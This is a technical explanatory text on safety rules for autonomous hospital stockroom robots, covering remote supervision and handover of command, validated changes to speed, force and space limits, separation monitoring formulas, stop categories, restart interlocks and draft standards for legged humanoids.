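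A simple checksum detects accidental corruption of a message, but an attacker who changes the message can calculate a new checksum. A code based on a secret key prevents this. An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again later, so the message also needs a time stamp or a sequence number.

The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazard. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and connecting another device must not create a hazard.

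Even good access control proves only that a command came from an authorised account or device. If the stockroom staff share one password, the robot's records will show the same user no matter who gave the order. If the remote operator has a valid login but is looking at the wrong aisle, the command will still pass authentication.

### What a supervisor may see and do

The Machinery Regulation adds a role that the old Directive did not have, the *supervisor* of autonomous mobile machinery. This person oversees the machine through a remote device, though not necessarily all the time. Annex III, point 3.2.4, requires such machinery to have a supervisory function "where relevant".

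The function must give the supervisor:

- a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in the area where it travels and works;
- alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require the supervisor to intervene.

It may let the supervisor do only the following:

- stop the machine;
- start it;
- bring it to a safe position and condition, so that it creates no further danger.

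These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly (such as by camera), and the protective devices are working. The machine must continue to perform its own safety functions while carrying out the supervisor's orders. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This last condition applies to the function rather than the person, so a console switched on in an empty office could arguably satisfy it. Constant watching would be hard to require, since the Regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. The alerts therefore have to be good enough to bring back someone who was doing something else.

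Someone who steers the machine from a distance is a *driver*, and different rules apply. The driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine safely, with aids such as cameras if the direct view is inadequate. Controls that could cause dangerous movements must generally return to neutral when the driver lets go. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time.

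ISO 10218 is of little use for proving compliance with the rules on supervisors and drivers. The European edition of Part 1 marks the old Directive's whole chapter on mobile machinery "Not covered", and the table in the European edition of Part 2 has no entry for that chapter. The supplier of the stockroom robot therefore needs another standard or its own evidence.

### Freeing the stuck robot

The robot has stopped between two trolleys because its scanner detects one of them a few centimetres from its side. The robot alerts an operator in another building, who uses the console to request command.

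When an operator requests control, the controller first checks the operator's login and whether anyone is using the pendant. If a technician is working on the arm, the request should fail. Otherwise the controller locks out the navigation software and the delivery queue, but the stop buttons in the stockroom still work.

The operator then looks at the video. The front camera shows one trolley and part of the aisle, but nothing behind the robot. The robot must not move yet, because the operator can't see the area it would move through. A ceiling camera would help more than a sharper picture from the front camera.

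The robot won't move because its scanner is working properly. If the operator suspends the scanner, the protective devices are no longer operational and the supervisory function must not allow the movement, so a supervisor can't free the robot by overriding the scanner.

The simplest solution is to call a stock clerk to pull the trolley away. This clears the scanner's field, so the supervisor can restart the robot. The hospital needs another solution at night, when no clerk is there.

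The supplier could have built in an escape manoeuvre, in which the robot slowly backs out the way it came, with a smaller scanner field that still covers its direction of travel. If the supplier assessed that field for the low speed, the protective devices remain operational, and the manoeuvre falls within the supervisor's right to move the machine to a safe position.

If the only way out is for the operator to disable the scanner and steer, the conditions for running with a disabled protective device apply, including controls that the operator has to keep holding and movement at reduced risk. Delay makes these conditions hard to meet from another building. Suppose the picture is 0.3 seconds old, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the stop command takes 0.1 seconds to arrive. At 0.5 m/s, the base travels 55 cm before it begins to brake. Even at 0.1 m/s, it travels 11 cm, which may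 be more than the gap to the trolley.

Once the robot is free, the operator has to give command back to the navigation software. The robot should stand still until the software has worked out where the robot is. If the operator closes the laptop without releasing command, the robot stops, but the lock may still shut everyone else out. A time limit on the lock solves this, and so does local priority, which lets a clerk at the robot claim command.

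Dickey notes that a user who modifies the equipment is acting as an integrator and must therefore meet the requirements of ISO 10218 Part 2. A hospital that adds the remote console itself takes on this role. Even where ISO 10218 does not apply, the hospital would have to assess the risks of a new way to command the robot.

### What the rules require of a handover

When nurses change shifts, the outgoing nurse passes on information about the patient, and the incoming nurse confirms understanding it and takes over. The rules for machinery contain parts of this procedure, but not the whole sequence. Hartmann and colleagues describe ISO 10218-2's conditions for activating remote control only in general terms, so those conditions may include a confirmation step. The Machinery Regulation's sections on control systems and mobile machinery set out no handover procedure.

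| Part of a handover | Closest rule in the Machinery Regulation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The supervisor receives an alert when intervention is necessary | Which person should respond |
| Acceptance | Using one control position blocks the others | Whether the new commander has to confirm |
| Awareness | The supervisor gets a complete and accurate view | Whether the supervisor has looked at it |
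| Fitness | Instructions state any special training; the design must limit fatigue and stress | Whether this person is trained and alert now |
| Time allowed | A remote-controlled machine stops if no validation signal arrives in time | How long a person has to respond |
| Record | The machine collects evidence of interventions in its software | Who had command at a given moment |
| Fallback | The machine stops if the driver loses control | Whom to alert if nobody responds |

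The lack of a required record of who holds command is surprising, because the Regulation contains several duties to keep data. Machines must log interventions and uploads of safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after an upload. "Intervention" seems to mean tampering with or changing the machine, since the Regulation uses the word that way elsewhere. Some autonomous machines must also keep data on their software's safety-related decisions for one year. Both duties serve only to show that the machine conforms when an authority gives reasons for requesting the data. If the robot crushed a clerk's foot during a remote manoeuvre, the log might show which software was running but not who was steering.

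The lack of a response time is easier to defend, because a stockroom robot can stop and wait until someone answers. A car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so rules for automated cars set a time for the driver to take over. Waiting is riskier in a corridor, where a robot may block a fire door.

The new commander's awareness matters most just before the robot moves again. A stopped robot will usually hurt nobody while that person works out what happened, but it may hurt someone if it is restarted too soon. A supplier can reduce this risk cheaply. The console could show why the robot stopped, where people are and which safeguards are active, and the robot could stay locked until the operator confirms having checked all three. The system could then record the operator's name and the time of confirmation.

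### Is a fleet manager a control station?

A fleet manager is a program that assigns jobs and routes to several robots. A software agent also chooses the jobs itself. For example, it might read the hospital's stock levels and send a robot before anyone asks. Both can set a robot moving, so it matters whether the rules for control stations apply to them.

The 2020 ISO draft defines a control station as a part of the robot system with one or more control devices for activating or deactivating functions. The definition doesn't mention a human user, so it could also cover a server. A server that can start twenty robots in a stockroom has more influence there than any pendant, and it would be odd if the rules blocked a second pendant but allowed the server's commands while a technician was teaching a robot arm.

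The draft's examples, however, are a control panel and a teach pendant, and a server in the hospital basement is not really part of the robot system. Many of the rules also assume that a person operates the controls by hand. Under the Machinery Regulation, control devices must be clearly visible, and a hazardous effect must require a deliberate action. A portable station needs an enabling device, which software can't squeeze or release.

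Treating the fleet manager as part of the control system may also protect people better. The Regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. It allows a machine in automatic mode to start without intervention as long as this causes no hazard. A supplier who treats the fleet manager this way therefore has to consider what happens if it sends a wrong order, instead of assuming that a person at a station will notice.

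Single-point-of-control may apply to a fleet manager whether or not it counts as a control station. The draft's definition refers to a "source of control", a broader term that easily includes a server that can start a robot. On that reading, a technician with the pendant locks out the fleet manager, and so does a remote operator who is steering. The designer also has to let people take command from the fleet manager at any time, because otherwise a program that runs day and night would count as the source in use and lock everyone else out.

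A software agent that logs in at the remote operator's console is harder to classify. The console is a control station, and the access control will accept the login if the account is valid. But the Regulation defines the supervisor as a person. If the hospital let the agent answer the robot's alerts overnight and assigned nobody to oversee it, then even if the agent answered every alert, the robot would have no supervisor in the legal sense.

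## Changing speed, force and space limits while the robot runs

A robot's limits on speed, force and space can change many times an hour while the mode and the commander stay the same. The stockroom robot might drive quickly down an empty aisle, slow down when a clerk appears, and keep its arm back while someone has the hatch open. The standards allow such changes if someone has validated beforehand every setting and the way the robot switches between them.

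### Space limits that move

*Limiting devices for industrial robot cells*, a guide from the robot maker ABB, explains three spaces in ISO 10218. The maximum space is everything the robot can reach, including its tool and workpiece. The operating space is the part its program uses, and the restricted space is the part that limiting devices keep the robot inside. Only the restricted space is a safe limit, because a program that never sends the arm over the aisle may still contain an error, or somebody may edit it.

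ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists four ways to limit motion: mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based and dynamic. A mechanical limit is a solid stop that blocks the arm. In software-based limiting, the safety controller compares the arm's position with a stored boundary and stops the arm if it crosses that boundary. *Dynamic limiting* changes the boundary during operation, so it can respond to changes in configuration or operating conditions, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. OSHA's manual, which follows the older edition, also accepts that the safeguards' logic and the robot's program may redefine the restricted space as the robot works.

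Suppose the stockroom hatch has a door with a switch. While the door is shut, the arm may reach right up to it. When a nurse opens it from the other side, the safety controller activates a boundary 50 cm further back, but the arm may still be at the hatch. The designer could miss this problem by validating each boundary without testing the change between them. ISO 13855 sets the speed of a reaching hand at 2 m/s, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 80 cm in that time. The door therefore needs a lock that holds until the arm has withdrawn.

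Changing a robot's speed limit also changes its restricted space, because OSHA's definition of that space includes the distance the robot travels after a limiting device triggers. If an arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and can brake from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds, it overshoots the boundary by 25 cm at 1 m/s and, with the same deceleration, by 80 cm at 2 m/s. Doubling the speed limit from 1 to 2 m/s therefore means pulling the software boundary back by 55 cm to protect the same walkway.

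The 2025 edition of Part 1 adds two safety functions, one that limits stopping time and one that limits stopping distance. Hartmann and colleagues report that for robots without them, the manufacturer must measure stopping at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and reach.

### Safety parameters

Each limit is set by stored values, such as a maximum speed, the coordinates of a boundary or a force threshold. Entering these safety parameters is called *parameterization*. The 2011 edition had no specific rules for it, but both parts of the 2025 edition have a clause on it. Hartmann and colleagues summarise these clauses as requiring checksums, identifiers, verification of the configuration and protection against unauthorised change.

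In a typical system, an engineer logs in with a password and enters the limits. The safety controller reads them back from its memory so the engineer can confirm that it stored them correctly. It then calculates a checksum and gives the configuration an identifier. The engineer copies both into the validation record, so anyone can later compare them with those on the robot.

These measures show that nobody has altered a parameter setting, but the setting may have been wrong from the start. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) therefore has a separate clause, 6.3.2, on verifying and validating the settings.

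A checksum normally covers all the stored settings, whichever one is active. It stays the same when the robot switches from its aisle speed to its corridor speed, because both speeds are already in the configuration. Comparing checksums can therefore distinguish choosing a validated setting from creating a new one, but it can't detect that the robot chose the wrong setting. The controller also needs to record which setting was active and when.

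### How reliable a changing limit must be

PL b, the general level for Class I robots, allows up to one dangerous failure in about 11 years of continuous running. This is ten times the rate allowed under PL d, the level required for Class II. The difference is reasonable because a Class I arm can't push with more than 50 newtons even when a limit fails. The manufacturer has to confirm this by testing the arm's maximum force.

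*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives Part 2's default performance levels (PL) for individual functions. Reduced speed and protective stops default to PL d, but the emergency stop defaults to only PL c. A designer may choose a different level through a more comprehensive risk assessment. The article describes the annex containing these defaults as informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it as normative, or mandatory.

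The older edition also required a "category 3" structure, in which a single fault must not disable the safety function. Designers usually achieve this with two independent channels. Markus Winter of KEBA says category 3 is no longer mandatory if the rate of dangerous failures is low enough.

When a limit can change, whatever selects the limit becomes part of the safety function. If ordinary navigation software can raise the speed cap from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s, a bug in that software can let the robot move too fast even if the safety controller enforces the selected cap perfectly. A common solution is to let ordinary software request a lower cap at any time, but require a safety-rated signal, such as a scanner reporting a clear aisle, before the cap goes up.

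### Speed and separation monitoring

In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot keeps far enough from people to stop before it touches them. A faster robot needs more distance, so the control system can either slow the robot as someone approaches or hold it still until they leave. OSHA says that when a design relies on a speed limit for safety, a safety function should monitor whether the robot exceeds it.

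The formula for the distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification on collaborative robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO has moved its formulas into Annex L of Part 2, which is mandatory. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms, which amount to:

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + C + Z

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot and vᵣ the robot's speed towards the person. Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, Tₛ the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking, and B the distance it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the detection field before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

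In this example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds, and the arm brakes at a constant rate and can stop from 1.0 m/s in 0.3 seconds. The allowances C and Z total 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
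| Robot moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **2.12 m** |

Doubling the robot's speed doubles its braking time and quadruples its braking distance. At both speeds, the distance the person walks is still the largest part of the total, so faster brakes help both by shortening the robot's path and by giving the person less time to approach.

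A control system can also use the formula in reverse. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does this to find the highest safe speed at the current distance. If a is the braking rate and A the sum of the allowances, the result is:

v_max = √(vₕ² + (a × Tᵣ)² + 2a × (S − A)) − a × Tᵣ − vₕ

With the same arm and a person 1.5 m away, this gives 1.43 m/s. The speed limit can then rise and fall continuously, so an engineer can't test every value. The engineer instead validates the rule that produces the limit, its inputs and its range.

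*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler rule. A laser scanner monitors a protective field and a larger warning field around it. The robot stops if someone enters the protective field and runs at its normal speed when the warning field is clear. When someone is in the warning field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the protective field. For the arm above, the protective field could end at 0.36 m, where the formula allows no movement, and the warning field at 2.12 m. The simpler rule is easier to check than the formula, but the robot runs somewhat slower. At 1.09 m, the rule gives 0.83 m/s, although the formula would allow 1.0 m/s.

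### Before software may raise the speed

For the arm to go from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s when the aisle looks empty, someone must already have validated the following:

- **Detection at the longer distance.** The sensor must reliably detect a person at 2.12 m from every direction they could come from, including from behind a shelf.
- **The whole reaction time**, from the moment the person enters the field to the moment the brakes start to act.
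- **Stopping from 2.0 m/s** with the heaviest load and the arm fully extended.
- **The monitoring of both speed limits**, at the required PL or SIL.
- **The order of the switch.** The longer distance must be clear before the speed rises. If the sensor fails, the robot must return to the lower limit or stop.

The assumed speed of the person also needs justification. The experiments in *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used a UR5 arm in a small workspace. They assumed that the person moves at 0.8 m/s and that the robot takes 0.23 seconds to react and stop, so the separation distance allowed 18 cm for the person's movement. At ISO 13855's 2 m/s for a reaching hand, it would have been 46 cm. A slower assumption may be right for someone sitting at a table, but the robot would have to switch to a different setting if that person could stand up and lunge.

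A robot's stopping time can be uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a walking robot's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The study could therefore give only a worst-case stopping distance based on measurements, which it does not present as certified. For such a robot, a test at one speed provides little evidence that a higher speed is safe.

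### Power and force limiting

Under *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch people, but not hard enough to injure them. According to OSHA, either the robot can be too weak or slow to cause injury, or safety functions can limit its speed, force and power, for example by using torque sensors in its joints.

The permitted force depends on the part of the body and the type of contact. Contact is *transient* when the arm bumps into someone who can move away, and *quasi-static* when it traps a body part against something, such as a hand against a shelf. Annex M of Part 2 gives limits for 29 regions of the body. The annex is advisory, but clause 6.3.3 requires the integrator to measure force and pressure. Pressure matters because a sharp corner can injure someone with a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. OSHA's manual says that designers should prevent any contact with sensitive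 areas such as the face and throat.

A force limit translates into a speed limit. The replanning study treats the body as a spring and limits the energy that a collision can transfer to it. If F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the body region, and m the combined effective mass of robot and body, then:

v_max = F ÷ √(k × m), where 1/m = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

Suppose the force limit is 280 newtons, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre, and the effective masses are 10 kg for the robot and 40 kg for the person. The maximum speed is then 0.63 m/s. If the arm picks up a box that adds 5 kg, the maximum speed falls to 0.54 m/s. A robot that carries different loads therefore needs either a speed limit for each load or one speed limit low enough for the heaviest load.

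The periodic checks that OSHA expects should therefore cover changes to the workpiece as well as to the settings. Hartmann and colleagues expect that applications that need higher speeds will often do better with separation monitoring or a fence.

### Switching between protective methods

Many applications combine the two methods. According to OSHA, the robot commonly runs fast when nobody is near, then slows so that any contact would be within the limits. This saves time, but neither method fully protects a person while the robot is slowing down, because it may be too close to stop before contact and still moving too fast for contact to be safe.

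Clause 5.14.3 of Part 2 covers transitions in collaborative applications, but ISO's free preview shows only its title. The 2011 edition already required designers to ensure that changing between autonomous and collaborative operation would not endanger anyone. The calculation needed for this follows from the two methods.

Suppose the arm in the example above moves at 2.0 m/s and has to slow to 0.6 m/s before anyone can touch it. This takes 0.52 seconds, including the reaction time. In that time the person walks 83 cm and the arm travels 75 cm. With the 20 cm of allowances, the robot must begin to slow when the person is 1.78 m away, compared with the 1.09 m that was enough at the lower speed.

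The robot should return to full speed only when the safety system can establish that the area is empty, because the scanner may lose sight of a clerk who crouches behind a trolley but is still in the aisle. A short delay before speeding up, or a slightly larger distance for speeding up than for slowing down, prevents the robot from switching back and forth when someone stands at the edge of the field.

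People nearby may not notice the switch. OSHA warns that one robot program can call another that uses a different speed or acceleration, which might surprise someone working within the robot's reach. A light that changes colour before the robot speeds up would give them time to step back, but it can't replace detecting people.

### Scanner fields on mobile robots

Because ISO 10218 excludes mobile platforms, two other standards cover the moving base. ISO 3691-4 (second edition, 2023) covers driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. R15.08 is the US standard for industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm. Part 1, for manufacturers, dates from 2020, and Part 2, for integrators, from 2023. ANSI, which approves US standards, requires a revision or reaffirmation roughly every five years, so buyers should check for a newer edition of Part 1.

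A mobile robot usually detects people with a laser scanner that stores several protective fields. The robot needs a longer field at higher speeds. If the base takes 0.2 seconds to react and then slows by 1 m/s every second, it travels 0.23 m before stopping from 0.5 m/s, and 1.43 m from 1.5 m/s. One long field for all speeds would be safe, but the robot would stop at every shelf it turned towards.

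The safety controller therefore switches fields by speed and direction:

1. Sensors on the wheels measure how fast the base is moving and which way it is turning.
2. The controller selects the stored field for that range of speeds and that direction.
3. Before the base speeds up, the longer field must be active and clear.
4. When the base slows down, the shorter field takes over only after the measured speed has dropped.
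5. If the measured speed doesn't match the active field, the base stops.

These field lengths usually cover the base's braking distance plus a margin, but not the distance a person covers while approaching, which Annex L includes. From 1.5 m/s, the base needs 1.7 seconds to stop, and a person can walk 2.7 m in that time. Someone coming towards the robot could therefore reach it while it is still braking. The humanoid study addresses the same problem at a light curtain by adding the speeds of the robot and the person. The risk assessment for a mobile base has to consider whether people can walk or run into its path.

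With switching by zone, the robot's limits depend on where it is. ISO 3691-4 divides the working area into zones according to clearance and access. It requires extra measures in an *operating hazard zone*, such as a narrow aisle with too little room beside the truck. These measures can include a lower speed and warnings. In the stockroom, the robot could use a narrower field to pass between two shelves and a wider one in the open area by the hatch.

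If the navigation software places the robot between the shelves when it is in the open, the software may select a field too narrow to detect a clerk at the robot's side. The signal that permits a narrower field must therefore be as reliable as the field itself. A supplier can use fixed markers that a safety-rated sensor reads, or let the navigation software switch only to more cautious settings.

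Adding a zone called "corridor" to the map would not be enough to let the robot work among visitors, because ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of areas open to the public.

### Settings that nobody has validated

A planner is the software that determines how the robot moves. It may switch among validated speeds, boundaries and fields any number of times. If it calculates and applies a new safety limit, the earlier validation doesn't cover that limit, even if the calculation is correct. For example, the planner might shorten the protective field at one end of the aisle after detecting that clerks rarely use that end in the afternoon.

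*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* shows how such a setting could arise. Its software tracks people in a robot cell, maps where they spend their time, and proposes a modified safety configuration. It then compares the proposal with the previous configuration on cost, cycle time and use of space. If an engineer validates the proposal before loading it, this is ordinary redesign with better data. If the software loaded it directly, the robot's limits would be based on where people had been so far, and would not protect the first person to come through a rarely used door.

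In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) present a controller that recalculates the robot's motion as it works. They argue that ordinary separation monitoring stops robots unnecessarily because it assumes that people move at a constant speed. Their controller also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between the robot and the person during a worst-case stop. They compared two versions with a standard industrial monitoring module, in simulation and on a UR10e arm. The second adjusts the robot's speed more and its path less, and on average it deviated 63 per cent less from the planned path than the first.

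The controller meets the separation rule by calculation, which is an advance over a fixed speed reduction. But if the robot goes faster because the controller predicts that a person will slow down, the measurement of that person's acceleration becomes part of the safety function. That measurement needs validation and a PL or SIL, like any other part of the function.

The best reply to this objection is that a planner's calculations need no validation if validated limits constrain its output. The planner can compute any path and speed, while a separate safety controller enforces a fixed boundary and the maximum speed that Annex L allows at the current distance. If the planner commands 1.8 m/s when the limit is 1.4 m/s, the safety controller slows or stops the robot. Work on runtime monitors for learned controllers extends this idea.

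The separate controller is essential because software that usually keeps the robot far enough from a person may not always do so. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control*, the robot moves as if springs and dampers pushed it away from the person's hand. The study recorded how long the robot was nevertheless closer than the calculated separation distance. An outer bound would have stopped the robot during those periods.

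An outer bound must be safe for the worst combination of conditions the planner could produce. Someone may have validated a speed of 2.0 m/s with the arm folded, and separately a 5 kg load with the arm moving slowly, but the planner could combine the high speed, the heavy load and full reach. The designer must either test that combination or have the safety controller forbid it. A bound that is safe for every combination is likely to make the robot slow, which gives the hospital a reason to ask for a looser one. If the planner could loosen the bound by itself, the bound would no longer limit what the planner can do.

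## Stopping the robot and letting it start again

A stop withdraws a robot's authority to move, and a restart returns it. Most of the safeguards described so far end in a stop. The rules cover in some detail how a robot must stop and how people must be protected when it starts again, but there is much less in them about whether it should resume the same job.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

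The stockroom robot makes a normal stop when its program ends or a clerk presses "stop" on its screen. It makes a protective stop when a safeguard detects danger, such as a person in the scanner's field. It makes an emergency stop when someone sees trouble and presses a red button.

| | Normal stop | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | The program or an operator | A safeguard or a safety function | A person at a red button |
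| What it overrides | Start commands | The program and any motion command | Every other function, in every mode |
| Power to the motors | Off, or on if the control system monitors the stop | Off, or on with monitored standstill | Off |
| Way back | A start command | A reset and a start, or automatic in some cases | Release of the button, then a separate start |

ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, gives the emergency stop high priority but doesn't allow it to weaken other protection. For example, pressing the button must not unlock the hatch door while the arm behind it is still moving.

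Despite this rank, the emergency stop is only a back-up. The Machinery Regulation does not allow it to replace other safeguards, because it works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time. This is probably why ISO 10218-2 sets its default reliability at PL c, one level below the default for a protective stop.

### Stop categories and monitored standstill

IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories by what happens to the power:

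- **Category 0:** The control system cuts power to the motors at once, and the brakes stop the robot.
- **Category 1:** The motors slow the robot under control, and the system cuts the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** The motors slow the robot and then stay powered to hold it in place.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. This needs the least from the control system, but the arm may leave its path and swing into a shelf that its program would have avoided. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path until the power is cut, but relies on a working controller. Designers often add a time limit, so that the power goes off after, say, half a second even if the arm is still moving.

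A category 0 or 1 stop removes the robot's ability to move as well as its authority. After a category 2 stop, the robot can still move, and only a safety function called monitored standstill enforces the loss of authority. The same function keeps the arm still before a person takes the handle in hand guiding. The safety controller records where each joint stopped and cuts the power if a joint drifts beyond a small tolerance. EU law similarly requires a stopped machine's motors to lose power, unless there is an operational reason to keep them powered and the control system monitors and maintains the stop.

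The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 extends the required stopping measurements to category 2 stops, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It also requires the arm to stay in a safe position if the power fails, and it addresses gravity and stored energy. An unpowered arm can still sag under a heavy box, and a gripper that needs air pressure to stay closed can drop the box.

### Reset before restart

A *restart interlock* keeps a stopped robot from moving until set conditions are met. Hartmann and colleagues list it among the safety functions that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not codify. Each part of the standard now has a clause on it, and Part 1 has an advisory diagram of how to build one. Their comparison does not give the conditions in those clauses, but ISO 13849-1 describes how a manual reset should work on machinery in general.

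Suppose a clerk has opened a gate into the stockroom aisle to pick up a fallen box, and the robot has made a protective stop. The return to work has three steps:

1. The cause of the stop goes away. The clerk leaves the aisle and shuts the gate.
2. The clerk presses a reset button outside the danger zone, at a point with a clear view of the aisle. The control system accepts the reset only if all the safeguards are working, and the robot stays still.
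3. The clerk gives a separate start command.

If shelves block the view, the designer can add a second button at the far end of the aisle. The clerk has to walk there, press it, and then leave and press the outer button within, say, 20 seconds. The walk makes the clerk look behind the shelves.

After an emergency stop, ISO 13850 requires a person to release the button by hand where it was pressed. Releasing it must allow a restart but not start the robot. A remote operator therefore can't cancel a stop made by a clerk in the aisle, who may know something that the cameras don't show.

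Two accidents in OSHA's manual show why restarting a robot needs more than one step. In the first, a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. The manual's possible causes include a missing or misapplied lock on the power supply, a badly placed switch, and a robot that moved just because its power came on, which electrical safety standards do not allow.

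In the second accident, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled the robot to resume its path, and the robot hit the worker. The sensor had correctly detected only that nothing was blocking the beam.

### When a robot may resume by itself

A delivery robot would be impractical if someone had to reset it every time a person crossed its path. EU law therefore lets a machine in automatic mode restart without human intervention, provided this creates no hazard.

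Whether an automatic restart creates a hazard depends largely on what the safeguard can detect. The scanner on the stockroom robot's base monitors the floor the robot is about to cross, so the robot can reasonably move on when that area is clear. A light curtain across the entrance to an aisle detects people only as they pass through it. Once a clerk has walked in, the beams are clear again even though the clerk is still in the aisle. Such a curtain needs a manual reset or a second sensor that covers the aisle.

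OSHA warns that pressure to resume work can lead people to neglect start-up steps and overlook where their colleagues are. Pressing a reset button 60 times a shift soon becomes a habit, so if a designer requires a manual reset where the scanner would be enough, staff may be less attentive at the stops that matter.

### When the control signal is lost

How a robot should respond to a lost signal depends on what the signal was for. If a technician is moving the arm with a radio pendant, the robot must stop, because the technician can no longer correct its motion. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 already required a protective stop in this case. It also required a separate deliberate action before the robot could move again once the link returned.

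The link to a fleet manager usually carries only jobs and routes. If it fails halfway through a delivery, the robot can finish the trip and wait, because its own scanner and brakes still protect people. A supervisor's link is different because the Machinery Regulation does not let an autonomous mobile machine operate while its required supervisory function is inactive. If that function runs over the hospital's network and the network goes down, the robot has to stop, even if all its onboard safeguards are working.

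While the network is down, the dispatcher may send an order, cancel it by telephone and give the job to a porter. The rule against unexpected starting keeps the robot still when the connection returns. But once a clerk presses start, the robot may take the cancelled order because it is the oldest in its queue. A designer can prevent this by giving each order an expiry time.

### Legged robots can fall when the power goes off

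Applying the brakes and cutting the power puts a robot bolted to the floor in a safe state, but it may make a two-legged robot fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, advises assuming that a humanoid locked in any pose is unstable.

The humanoids in the report's survey average 163 cm and 66 kg. If one of that height fell like a rigid, uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6.9 m/s, nearly 28 times the speed limit for a robot arm in manual mode. A real humanoid would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it would still be as heavy as a person and made of metal and hard plastic.

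A category 1 stop could keep the robot from falling by letting it plant both feet and kneel before it cuts its power. This is compatible with EU law, under which an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary and must not create additional risks. But if kneeling takes two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m before the robot is down. Kneeling also depends on the balance software, and a fault in that software may be why someone pressed the emergency stop. A designer then has to choose between a stop that relies on possibly faulty software and one that lets the robot fall.

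Many safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards. Prather and Keller point out that a walking humanoid may need extra movements, such as recoiling or swinging an arm, to reach a stable position, and that these can endanger people nearby. In their view, designers cannot eliminate the hazards of an actively balanced robot and can only reduce the risk and judge what remains.

That judgement is difficult to make with the usual performance levels, which measure dangerous failures per hour. This measure suits a relay or a scanner, but a robot can fall without any part having failed, because its balance depends on the floor, its load and how hard someone bumps into it. In September 2025, the study group found no published test method for validating balance as a safety function. It proposed several, including one that deliberately destabilises the robot and measures the impact forces,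 the recovery time and the robot's final pose.

The report also outlines a way to apply separation monitoring. When a person comes within a certain distance, perhaps the robot's own height, or farther in the direction it is moving, the robot stands nearly still with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. Prather and Keller offer this as an illustration, not as a recommended requirement. In a stockroom aisle with a clerk on each side, the robot would have no safe direction to fall.

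Restarting a humanoid is also harder than restarting an arm. An arm resumes from where it stopped, but a fallen humanoid first has to stand up, a large movement that passes through several unstable poses. The person who resets it therefore needs to check a wider area than the robot was working in.

### ISO 25785-1 and the Chinese standards

ISO 25785-1, the first international safety standard written for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", is still a draft. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, which implies that cutting the power may be dangerous. According to BSI's description of the project, a new standard is needed because ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

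In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft open for consultation, a stage normally followed by two more rounds of voting before publication. DIN, the German standards body, says a parallel European project began in January 2026. The public summary describes the draft's scope but not its stop requirements, so it doesn't show whether an emergency stop may let the robot kneel first.

The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a legged stockroom robot might be covered in the locked stockroom but not in the visitors' corridor. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid that normally walks by itself and occasionally accepts remote steering appears to stay within the scope.

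A second project, ISO 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but ISO lists it only as a working draft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) summarised a guide that reviewed five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published.

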